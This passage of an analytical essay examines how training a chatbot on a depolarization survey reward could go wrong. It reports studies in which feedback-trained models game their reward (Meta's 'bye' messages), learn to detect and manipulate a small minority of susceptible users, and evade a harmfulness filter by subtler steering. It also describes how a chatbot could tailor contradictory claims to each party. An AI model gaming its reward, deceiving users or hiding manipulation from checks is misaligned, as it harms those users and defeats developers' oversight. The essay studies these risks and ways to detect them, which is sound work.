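Developers often retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements as the chatbot changes. According to the study's calculation, this should reduce extremal failures but not regressional ones. For a depolarization reward, fresh surveys would catch replies that the reward model rates highly but that don't change real people's answers. They would miss replies that change people's answers but not their feelings, because they would contain the same error as the old surveys. The experiments could not show this second problem, since the judgements in them were correct by definition.

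#### Wrong causes and other people's goals

Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Curious users may ask more questions about the other party and also warm to it more. A reward model would learn to associate these questions with smaller gaps, and training would push the chatbot to get every user to ask them. Incurious users would then ask more questions but feel the same about the other party.

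In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal games the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a possibly legendary story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, party activists who learned that survey answers train a popular chatbot could report suddenly warmer feelings toward the other party after every conversation that favoured their own side. Training would then make such conversations more common.

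The chatbot itself can game the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the designer rewards an agent by a metric, and the agent changes some cause of the metric that the designer had ignored because it was unobserved or had always been constant. The way people interpret a thermometer question is plausibly such a cause. It may differ little between the groups in an experiment, so researchers can usually ignore it when they compare them. But once training selects replies by their scores, it favors any reply that changes the interpretation in a way that improves the score.

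### A reward that depends on the user's state

A mathematics problem has the same answer whatever a model writes about it, but a depolarization reward depends on the answers of a person who has just spent ten minutes talking with the model. Anything that changes those answers changes the reward. Warmer feelings toward opponents would change them, but so would a wish to please, a new reading of the question, or boredom that makes people choose the middle of every scale.

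Manheim and Garrabrant define metric manipulation as intervening to set the metric directly without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching. A chatbot can't edit the questionnaire, but it can influence the person who fills it in.

The chatbot doesn't need to plan any of this or have any information about the survey. If two replies earn the same score, training reinforces them equally, even if one changes how people feel and the other changes only how they answer. Which kind of reply becomes more common depends on which is easier to find and raises the score more. In the experiment on partisan expectations, changes in feeling were small and mostly short-lived, so changing the answers may well be easier, but no one has compared the two under training.

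Subtracting the first rating from the second gives only partial protection. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a small language model to persuade a simulated listener and probed the listener's belief after every turn. It rewarded the change in belief because rewarding the level would have credited the persuader with "a receptiveness it did not create". Over a whole conversation, the rewards for each turn add up to half the difference between the final and initial belief. The depolarization reward *R* also uses subtraction so that a chatbot gets no reward for warmth users already felt toward the other side.

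But the training method in that study compares several conversations that start from the same listener. The initial belief therefore cancels out, and only the final belief determines which conversation scores higher. A chatbot trained this way on *R* would have the same incentive to get the best possible final answer by any means. The persuasion study added a separate reward for the conversation's outcome to limit this. Depolarization has no equally obvious outcome to reward, because the goal is to change how people feel and behave long after the chat.

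### Models trained on users' reactions

The best evidence from real users comes from Meta, whose engineers trained a chatbot partly on users' heart-shaped "love" reactions to messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that their reward model learned from a million labelled examples. Before the engineers used it to train the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions across ten versions of the chatbot.

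The engineers then trained three versions with different weights on predicted love, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users:

| Weight on predicted love | Change in love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart and say goodbye at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. This looks like causal Goodhart, with the pleasant chat causing both the heart and the goodbye. The most heavily trained version of the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

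The extra reactions were real, and the engineers attribute them mostly to a more cheerful tone. So the training improved what it measured, but worsened some things the love reward left out. For a developer of a depolarization reward, the most worrying number is the 0.95, because a reward model can rank existing chatbots almost perfectly and still be easy to game in training. Meta's engineers could detect the gaming by searching for a word, but a reply that subtly changed how people use a thermometer scale would be much harder to spot.

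#### Training that targets a minority

A more harmful possibility is that the chatbot manipulates only the people on whom manipulation works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate users. They started from a model with ordinary safety training and rewarded it for positive feedback in four kinds of conversation. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to deceive users, manipulate them, or encourage choices that would hurt them, depending on the setting.

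In a setting modelled on therapy, the researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning that those users gave good feedback to harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from background information and manipulated them, while it treated everyone else properly. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers didn't try such a mixture in their political setting, where every simulated user rewarded agreement. There the model often agreed with users from the start, and by the end of training it endorsed even the most extreme views.

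Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the individual paid raters who judge its replies, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share. When users give the score, the model can learn about them from their own messages. In a conversation about politics, a chatbot may need only a sentence or two to tell which side someone is on and how strongly they feel.

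A depolarization reward would also favour targeting a few users. If a certain kind of pressure got 2% of users to report a gap 50 points smaller, the average reward would rise by one point. Affective polarization fell by the same amount in the experiment where people followed opposing news sources for a month. Detecting harm to so few people would require a very large sample.

Removing bad examples from the training data did not reliably solve the problem. Williams and colleagues used another language model to veto conversations that looked harmful, which helped in some settings. In one setting, however, the model being trained stopped telling outright lies and learned to steer users away from their request instead, which is harder to detect.

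The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into them. The results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and target such users if they exist, but they don't show how many real people would raise their thermometer ratings under pressure or flattery.

#### Larger models and entrenched partisans

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used the same political task in a newer study with a better comparison group, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half of the simulated users were gameable. In the political task, these users' messages sounded ideologically entrenched, and they rewarded replies that matched their views. The other half sounded open to other views, and their feedback came closer to rewarding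 a balanced answer.

The researchers measured how much more closely the replies matched the user's ideology when the user was entrenched rather than open-minded. This difference tended to be greater in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between model size and the greatest difference during training. In a therapy task the correlation was −0.84, meaning that larger models tended to exploit susceptible users less.

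Eshuijs and colleagues altered a third task step by step and traced the reversal to two features, the model's assigned role and whether its instructions described the user as vulnerable. Larger models behaved more cautiously when their instructions told them they were a therapist and the user was vulnerable. When the model was a general assistant and had only the user's writing style to go on, larger models were better at detecting and exploiting that cue. A depolarization chatbot would probably resemble the general assistant, since users would reveal their partisanship through their writing and nobody would label them as vulnerable. The users who sound most entrenched may also have the widest thermometer gaps, which would give the chatbot the most room to earn a reward.

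Testing the models in advance would not have given much warning. Before training, the difference in how they treated the two groups had no statistically significant relationship with their size or general capability. Qwen models of three sizes all treated the two groups the same at the start of the therapy task, but after training the size of the difference varied widely between them.

The sample is small for a correlation, and all eleven models are tiny compared with the leading chatbots of 2026. The simulated feedback also seems unreliable, because when a second language model played the users, its scores agreed poorly with those of the first. In the political task, the reward came from users' approval, so entrenched users rewarded agreement by design. Under a depolarization reward, agreeing with them would be rewarded only if it also narrowed the gap.

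### Training on people's opinions

In persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a reward model pick a chatbot's replies to maximize measured attitude change, a target closer to a depolarization score than approval is. With this method, a small open-source chatbot moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, matching a much larger commercial one. Commercial chatbots gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice. Across the open-source chatbots, accuracy fell by about as many percentage points as persuasion rose. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told a chatbot to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Because the score did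 not include accuracy, rewarding opinion change made the chatbots less accurate even though inaccuracy did not help them persuade.

The closest match to the reward itself is a simulation by Sparr. Each simulated user had an opinion between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), drawn from two overlapping groups centred on −0.5 and 0.3. A recommender showed users political articles and earned a point for each click on an article that was centrist or leaned slightly left or right. It earned nothing for clicks on more partisan articles and lost a point if the user quit the platform.

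Sparr's users mostly clicked on articles close to their own views. Articles slightly to one side of a user's opinion moved that opinion toward them, while very distant articles moved it away. So to get any reward from far-right users, the recommender first had to shift their opinions. It learned to show them right-wing articles until they were moderate enough to click on ones that only leaned right, and it did the same for far-left users with left-wing articles.

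Sparr tested the trained recommender on 1,000 users. Their opinions narrowed into two large clusters near −0.25 and 0.25, with a small one at 0. The opinions settled where the reward stopped increasing. Users at −0.25, for example, already clicked on left-leaning articles, which gave the recommender the full reward. If a chatbot were rewarded for narrowing a gap, its reward might keep increasing until the gap reached zero.

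About 23% of the users quit, compared with 15% under a recommender rewarded for clicks on any article. The far left and far right were the hardest groups to serve. In survey-based training, people who leave before the second questionnaire get no score. Unless the developer counts them as failures, a chatbot could raise its average by driving away the people it can't depolarize.

The simulation is weak evidence about real opinions. Sparr chose the equations for opinion change by hand and had no data from real users to fit them to. The depolarization reward was also not the only one that produced clustering, since the recommender rewarded for all clicks drew people into two groups, near −0.5 and 0.25. Clicks depended directly on what users believed, so the recommender could not earn points from people whose reported views changed while their real ones stayed the same.

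## Would flattery earn the reward?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Training on users' approval encourages it, because people tend to approve of replies that flatter them. A depolarization reward depends only on changes in survey answers, and flattery could make those answers either more or less polarized.

Suppose the Democratic voter from the first example complains to the chatbot about harsh immigration policies, and the chatbot replies that the voter is clearly thoughtful and open-minded. The compliment could put the voter in a good mood that lasts into the second survey and raises their rating of the Republican Party. Or the voter might accept the description and try to live up to it, since rating the other party at 20 doesn't seem very open-minded. Either way, the gap narrows and the chatbot earns a reward.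 If the chatbot instead agreed with the voter and added more reasons for their view, the voter could feel surer of their own side and colder toward the other, and the reward would be negative.

A chatbot can flatter a person with a compliment or endorse their opinion by saying "you're right", and researchers often call both sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, warn that the term has no consistent definition and that people apply it to anything from agreeing with a false claim to withholding criticism. The distinction matters here because most experiments on endorsement suggest that it would lower a depolarization score, while hardly any experiments isolate the effect of compliments.

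### Sycophantic advice that narrowed disagreement

The largest experiment on the question comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a pool of 30, including sharing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger a little or a lot.

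In about a third of cases, participants then decided without a chat. In the rest, they first talked for around three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of these conversations used ordinary instructions, and the other half used the same instructions plus one sentence telling the chatbot to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for one choice or another and had a language model check which of them the chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. In all 30 tasks, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

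Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the difference between the average choice of people who first leaned up and that of people who first leaned down. If *y* is the final choice, measured in standard deviations, the polarization *P* and the effect of the chatbot are:

$$P = \bar{y}_{up} - \bar{y}_{down}, \qquad \Delta P = P_{chat} - P_{no\ chat}$$

Without a chat, *P* was about 1.03. After talking with the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned up chose 0.11 lower than they would have without it, and people who had leaned down chose 0.10 higher. The two groups therefore ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which removed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect:

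| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood of raising an argument if it supported the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of its arguments that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap compared with no chat | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Few specialists predicted this result. Of 249 researchers who read a description of the experiment, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring them together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

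Conlon and Schwardmann think that the ordinary chatbot's information outweighed its bias. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons on the other side, so even a few of them can matter more than many familiar ones. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked with the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less. It should have narrowed the gap more if the explanation were instead that participants noticed the flattery and reacted against it.

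### How far the result carries over to politics

The measure *P* works like *G*, the gap between two groups' average positions, except that it groups people by their first leaning instead of their party. Participants gave only a direction at first and a full answer later, so the experiment has no before-and-after score for any one person and could not have supplied the reward *R*. Instead, it compares people who chatted with people who didn't, which also removes any change that would have happened anyway.

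The decisions were unlike most political disputes. The closest was whether to support a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Someone who has just heard of this policy has little reason to defend a first impression, and a chatbot can easily mention something they haven't thought of. A committed partisan has usually heard the main arguments about abortion and may feel disloyal for changing their mind. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, which is some reason to expect it elsewhere. But Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger polarizing effects where people's identity is at stake.

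Experiments on political topics support that caution. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk with chatbots, most of them about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's positions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard chatbots in these experiments had no effect, so the benefit of ordinary advice may disappear when the subject is politics. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that some chatbots in the third experiment offered facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

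None of this research used feeling thermometers, and the nearest evidence on feelings toward an opponent comes from personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. A quarrel with a friend differs from dislike of a party, but a chatbot that takes the user's side could plausibly harden feelings toward the other side in either case.

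### What a polarization score would select for

A chatbot can score well on depolarization and still be sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment flattered people and favoured their side of the question, yet it narrowed the gap by a fifth. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all of them also gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A developer who started from any of these models and looked only at the polarization score could see it clearly improve while the sycophancy remained.

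In the same experiment, the less sycophantic of the two chatbots narrowed the gap more, so a reward for narrowing would favor it. Across tasks, each additional 10 percentage points in the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations less narrowing. Rewarding a chatbot for narrowing the gap could therefore teach it to raise more of the arguments its users had neglected, which would make it less sycophantic than a chatbot trained on approval.

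However, this pressure would mainly affect the chatbot's arguments. Of the three measures of sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann used, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how much the gap narrowed, and flattering language predicted it least. The comparison is only correlational, because the extra sentence in the instructions made the chatbot more one-sided, agreeable and flattering all at once. Still, it is consistent with what Rathje and colleagues found when they separated facts from validation. A chatbot rewarded for reducing issue polarization might stop telling users they are right but keep calling them brilliant, because the compliments would barely reduce its reward.

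Compliments could also increase because developers usually combine several rewards, one of which often measures how much users like the replies. If praise raises that reward without changing the polarization score, training will favour it. People may want only so much praise, though. Participants rated Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a 5-point scale.

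Agreeing with users can also raise the score if the agreement seems to come from an opponent, as with the other-party chatbot that took users' side in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. An ordinary assistant has no party, so users learn nothing new about the other side when it agrees with them.

### Compliments without agreement

A chatbot can praise people while disagreeing with them, for example by opening with a compliment and then arguing for the opposite view. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. It can be directed at the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument").

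Praise is excessive when it goes beyond what the user has earned. If *O* is the amount of praise in a reply and *W* is the amount that the situation warrants, the excess *X* is:

$$X = \max(0,\; O - W)$$

The warranted amount of praise rises with how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. A child who adds 5 and 5 deserves some encouragement, but a mathematics professor doesn't. Vennemeyer and colleagues compute the excess separately for praise of the person, process and outcome, then add the results with different weights.

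By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was much more common on tasks with no single correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively on 0.3% of chemistry questions and 41.9% of moral reasoning tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so on 53.9% of the moral tasks. Political conversations resemble moral reasoning more than chemistry, so a chatbot would probably enter depolarization training with a strong habit of praising people, which training would only have to reinforce.

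A chatbot could earn the reward through flattery without becoming more agreeable. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreement and praise correspond to different directions in the internal activity of several language models. They could strengthen or weaken one behaviour without affecting the other by adding or subtracting activity along its direction. A reward that discouraged agreement would therefore not necessarily discourage praise.

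#### Does praise change how people answer?

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to vary praise and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, which was associated with greater trust in it. But users found the complimentary chatbot less authentic when it adopted their views (3.55 on a 7-point scale) than when it kept presenting both sides (4.03). They found the neutral chatbot more authentic when it agreed with them (4.09) than when it didn't (3.71).

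If a depolarization reward led a chatbot to combine compliments with balanced arguments, users might have little reason to suspect flattery. One participant who talked with such a chatbot liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". But participants' opinions about self-driving cars didn't change significantly overall, and Sun and Wang caution that their findings may not apply to more polarizing subjects.

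The experiment also does not fully separate praise from agreement, because the instructions for the complimentary chatbot included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which endorses the user's opinion. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and similar qualities and the neutral one 4.81.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) isolates endorsement more carefully. Its experiments gave the chatbots identical instructions about tone and varied only how they responded to people's views. An experiment on praise would have every chatbot make the same arguments against the user's position but only some add compliments, then ask participants to rate both political parties on a feeling thermometer. No published experiment seems to have done this.

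The evidence on goodwill is indirect. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which praise from a computer affected people's mood, trust and judgements even when they knew it was insincere. But Lira Luttges and colleagues' chats about cats and dogs showed that a pleasant conversation doesn't automatically warm people toward their opponents. Praise during a political conversation might work better, because the person would feel good while thinking about the other party.

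Some evidence supports the first step of the other route, in which users live up to a flattering description. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. It is much less clear whether this would affect their ratings of other people. Someone who feels unusually empathetic might rate opponents more warmly to match, but someone who feels unusually intelligent might look down on them more.

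### Where respectful listening ends

Chatbots that listen well do seem to reduce hostility, and they use some of the same means as flattery. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants discussed whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on, such as gun regulation or the war in Ukraine. Every political chatbot argued against the participant's position, but the chatbots differed in manner:

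- An unreceptive chatbot avoided phrases that signal openness and used phrases that signal the opposite.
- A receptive chatbot hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and avoided flatly contradicting it. Only the first experiment included this version.
- A listening chatbot did the same and also asked questions at the end of every message.

A control group had a pleasant chat with a chatbot about firefighters.

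The counterarguments moved people's positions regardless of the chatbot's manner. Compared with the control group, positions became less extreme by 0.27 standard deviations after talking with the listening chatbot and by 0.28 after talking with the unreceptive one. Manner affected feelings much more. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward a person who disagreed with them on the issue, and the listening chatbot increased this warmth by 0.23 standard deviations more than the chat about firefighters and by 0.55 more than the unreceptive chatbot. Being argued with rudely thus seems to have made people colder toward their human opponents. A reward based on issue polarization would be about the same for the polite and rude chatbots, while a reward based on warmth would be much higher for the polite one.

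Endorsement can't explain the extra warmth, because all the political chatbots opposed the user. Hruschka and Appel looked at whether people had felt a shared warmth with the chatbot. Participants felt more of it with the listening chatbot, and those who felt more later described their opponents as less selfish, hypocritical and mean, and as more intelligent, open-minded and empathetic. The link between shared warmth and thermometer ratings was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence that goodwill toward a chatbot extends to other people, although the researchers didn't vary the goodwill directly.

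Flattery might produce the same goodwill as good questions with less effort. A chatbot might also learn to flatter sooner in training, because a compliment works in almost any conversation, while asking a good question requires following what the user is saying.

The listening chatbot also raised people's intellectual humility, measured by statements such as being open to new information on the issue. Its effect on behaviour seems to have been narrower, since participants used more receptive language while talking with it but not when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

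#### Opposing users without courtesy

A friendly manner may matter less in some settings. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot about topics such as voting by mail. Some participants defended their own view, which the researchers call a "congruent" dialogue, while the chatbot took the opposite side. Others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it.

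The researchers measured how differently participants rated people who agreed and disagreed with them. This difference shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more when the chatbot opposed participants' true views than when it defended them. Participants' positions also moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an articulate chatbot support their real opinions discouraged people from reconsidering them, which fits the evidence that endorsement lowers the score. But the two groups also had different writing tasks, and about 17% of those asked to argue against their own view didn't do so.

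When people defended their own view in Zhu and colleagues' study, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot debated them combatively or looked for common ground. This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that an unreceptive chatbot did harm. But Zhu and colleagues presented the conversation as a role-playing game with an outspoken acquaintance at a party, so participants may have taken the bluntness as part of the game.

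The gain in warmth had disappeared when participants returned two weeks later. However, in that second session they answered questions about opponents on a different issue, so the result can't show whether their warmer feelings toward the original opponents had lasted.

#### Telling the two apart

Listening and flattery are hard to tell apart from a single phrase. Sun and Wang's instructions for their complimentary chatbot included "I completely understand your perspective!", which could also appear in instructions for a good listener. Vennemeyer and colleagues would not count it as praise, because it acknowledges a view without evaluating anyone. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader typology by Du and colleagues that includes aligning with a user's emotional state, so a sympathetic reply could be sycophantic even if it contained no praise.

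Developers could test for flattery by giving the chatbot strong and weak arguments for the same position and comparing its praise. A flatterer calls both arguments insightful, whereas a good listener's responses depend on what the user contributes. It asks a different question after a careful argument than after a careless one, and keeps disagreeing where it has reason to.

Automating such a check would be difficult. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether praise was excessive, it ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one only about 70% of the time, compared with 92% for their own measure. Two teachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience also reached only moderate agreement, 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more accurate measure also needs an estimate of how good the user's contribution was. Chemistry questions have an answer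 key, but a political version would need a standard for good arguments that both sides accept.

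## Could the chatbot score well by telling each side what it wants to hear?

A chatbot that can tell which party a user supports could lower perceived issue polarization by telling every user that most of their opponents agree with them. Suppose Democrats are at 2 on the 7-point immigration question and Republicans are at 6, and everyone knows it. The chatbot tells Democrats that most Republicans are at 3, and tells Republicans that most Democrats are at 5. If users believe the chatbot, both groups will report a gap of one point instead of four. The two messages can't both be true, because the first implies that the parties are at 2 and 3 and the second implies that they are at 5 and 6. In this example both are false, because the parties are still at 2 and 6.

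Telling users that the other side agrees with them would probably score higher than simply agreeing with them, which can leave them colder toward the other side. A Democrat would find "Most Republicans think so too" just as pleasant to hear as "you're right", but it also makes Republicans seem closer.

The agreeing other-party chatbot in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* supports part of this, because it made participants see the parties as closer together. But the researchers had assigned it the role of a single party member. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would believe an ordinary assistant that made claims about a whole party, or whether training would lead a chatbot to make opposite claims to the two sides. The rest is an inference from the reward *R*, which uses one person's answers before and after one conversation and so doesn't compare what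 the chatbot told different people.

### When each side gets its own answer

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a chatbot should answer controversial questions with the text that earns "maximum equal approval", meaning the highest approval rate that both sides can share. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that the parties to a dispute will accept as a fair account of their views, even though they still disagree. The paper suggests that a model could learn to predict each side's approval and then guide a chatbot's training, as reward models already do.

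Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition and tested it. Let *s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) and *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' approval of answer *y* to question *x*. The Pareto frontier *P*(*x*) is the set of answers that nobody can improve on for one side without making them worse for the other. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval differs least:

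$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

Without the frontier, an answer that everybody hated would count as perfectly neutral.

For the test, the researchers chose 20 American controversies over values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They collected ten questions about each, nearly all from Reddit, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Each question got eight answers, five of which were the ordinary replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with the trade-offs.

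Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four of the issues and read one answer about each issue. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

People who disagreed about an issue often approved of the same answer. Every issue had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. Most of the ordinary replies pleased liberals more than conservatives. GPT's replies, for example, averaged 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives.

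The balanced answer does best only if everyone has to get the same answer. In the table below, the first three rows come from the study, and the last row combines the two one-sided answers. The averages give both sides equal weight.

| What the chatbot gives people | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-voiced answer for all | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Liberal-voiced answer for all | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
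| Balanced answer for all | 0.68 | 0.69 | about 0.69 |
| Each side's own answer | 0.74 | 0.75 | about 0.75 |

The tailored chatbot gets more approval than the balanced one, and the two sides' scores still differ by only 0.01. Anyone who looked only at those scores would think the tailored chatbot was as even-handed as the balanced one and better liked.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Choosing an answer for each side separately always gives at least as much total approval as choosing one for both:

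$$\max_{y_1} s_1(x,y_1) + \max_{y_2} s_2(x,y_2) \;\geq\; \max_{y} \left[ s_1(x,y) + s_2(x,y) \right]$$

The totals are equal only if both sides like the same answer best, which is rare for questions that divide people. In PARETO, conservatives liked the conservative-voiced answer best on 85% of issues, and liberals liked the liberal-voiced one best on 70%.

The study didn't measure whether anyone's view of the other side changed, and people can approve of an answer without becoming less polarized. A conservative who likes a conservative-voiced answer may well come away colder toward liberals. But a depolarization reward also adds up scores from separate conversations, so a chatbot could give each party's supporters whatever message narrows the gap for them.

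Asking users whether the chatbot is fair would hardly help detect this. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower on average for balanced answers than for answers that took the participant's side. People apparently find an answer that argues their own case about as fair as one that presents both sides.

Stray and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their data. Balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10% on average compared with taking the participant's side, so they think balanced chatbots could become popular even among partisans. By the same reasoning, a developer who rewarded approval would have only a modest incentive to allow tailoring. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services, because people objected to seeing the other side included at all. Training could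 therefore produce a chatbot that gives balanced answers on most subjects and tailors them on the few where tailoring raises approval most.

Tailoring would also remove a possible safeguard for accuracy. Stray and colleagues expect maximum equal approval to push chatbots toward the facts, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They haven't tested this, and it could work only if both sides read the same answer. If a chatbot falsely tells a Democrat that most Republicans want more immigration, Republicans, who are most likely to object, never see the message.

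### Asking as two different people

A developer can check for tailoring with a paired-user test, in which testers pose as users with opposing views, ask the chatbot the same question, and compare the replies. Each reply might look reasonable by itself, so someone reading one conversation at a time wouldn't notice a contradiction.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran an unusually thorough version with 7,500 conversations across six chatbots. A scripted user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's view varied. Two language models scored each answer and recorded refusals separately. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When asked to guess the user's politics, all six chatbots could tell liberal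 users from conservative ones.

The chatbots behaved very differently on abortion. GPT-5.5 took a position 93% of the time, averaging 4.8 with strongly conservative users and 8.4 with strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash took a position only about a quarter of the time, but when it did, its averages ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 depending on the user. Gemma 4 declined to take a position with any user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only about 3% of its answers to anyone else, which is also unequal treatment, though a test that compared only the positions would not detect it.

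A refusal doesn't rule out tailoring either. DeepSeek declined to say whether abortion should be legal, but only after replying to the user's own statements about abortion. Its replies to the last statement averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. A paired-user test therefore needs to compare whole conversations.

An average across users can hide whether a chatbot tells each side what it wants to hear. A chatbot that scores 8 with liberals and 2 with conservatives averages 5, the same as one that gives everybody a neutral answer. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok whose averages on abortion were 5.10 and 4.72, counting refusals as 5. The older version accommodated users on both sides, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives. Developers would have to repeat the test for every release to catch changes like this.

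How much the chatbots adapted to the user depended heavily on the subject. On climate change, four of the six gave strong sceptics and strong believers nearly identical answers, and all six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathized with it. Grok was the clearest exception on climate. On a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 with strong sceptics. Every chatbot adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question Timoneda included because nothing was at stake.

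Timoneda concludes that these chatbots can all adapt to the user and that their restraint on politics is a policy. If so, they can already tailor their answers, and depolarization training would only have to reward doing so on subjects where developers now suppress it. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users suggest that training can teach a model to treat people differently according to what they reveal.

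### What a simple pair can miss

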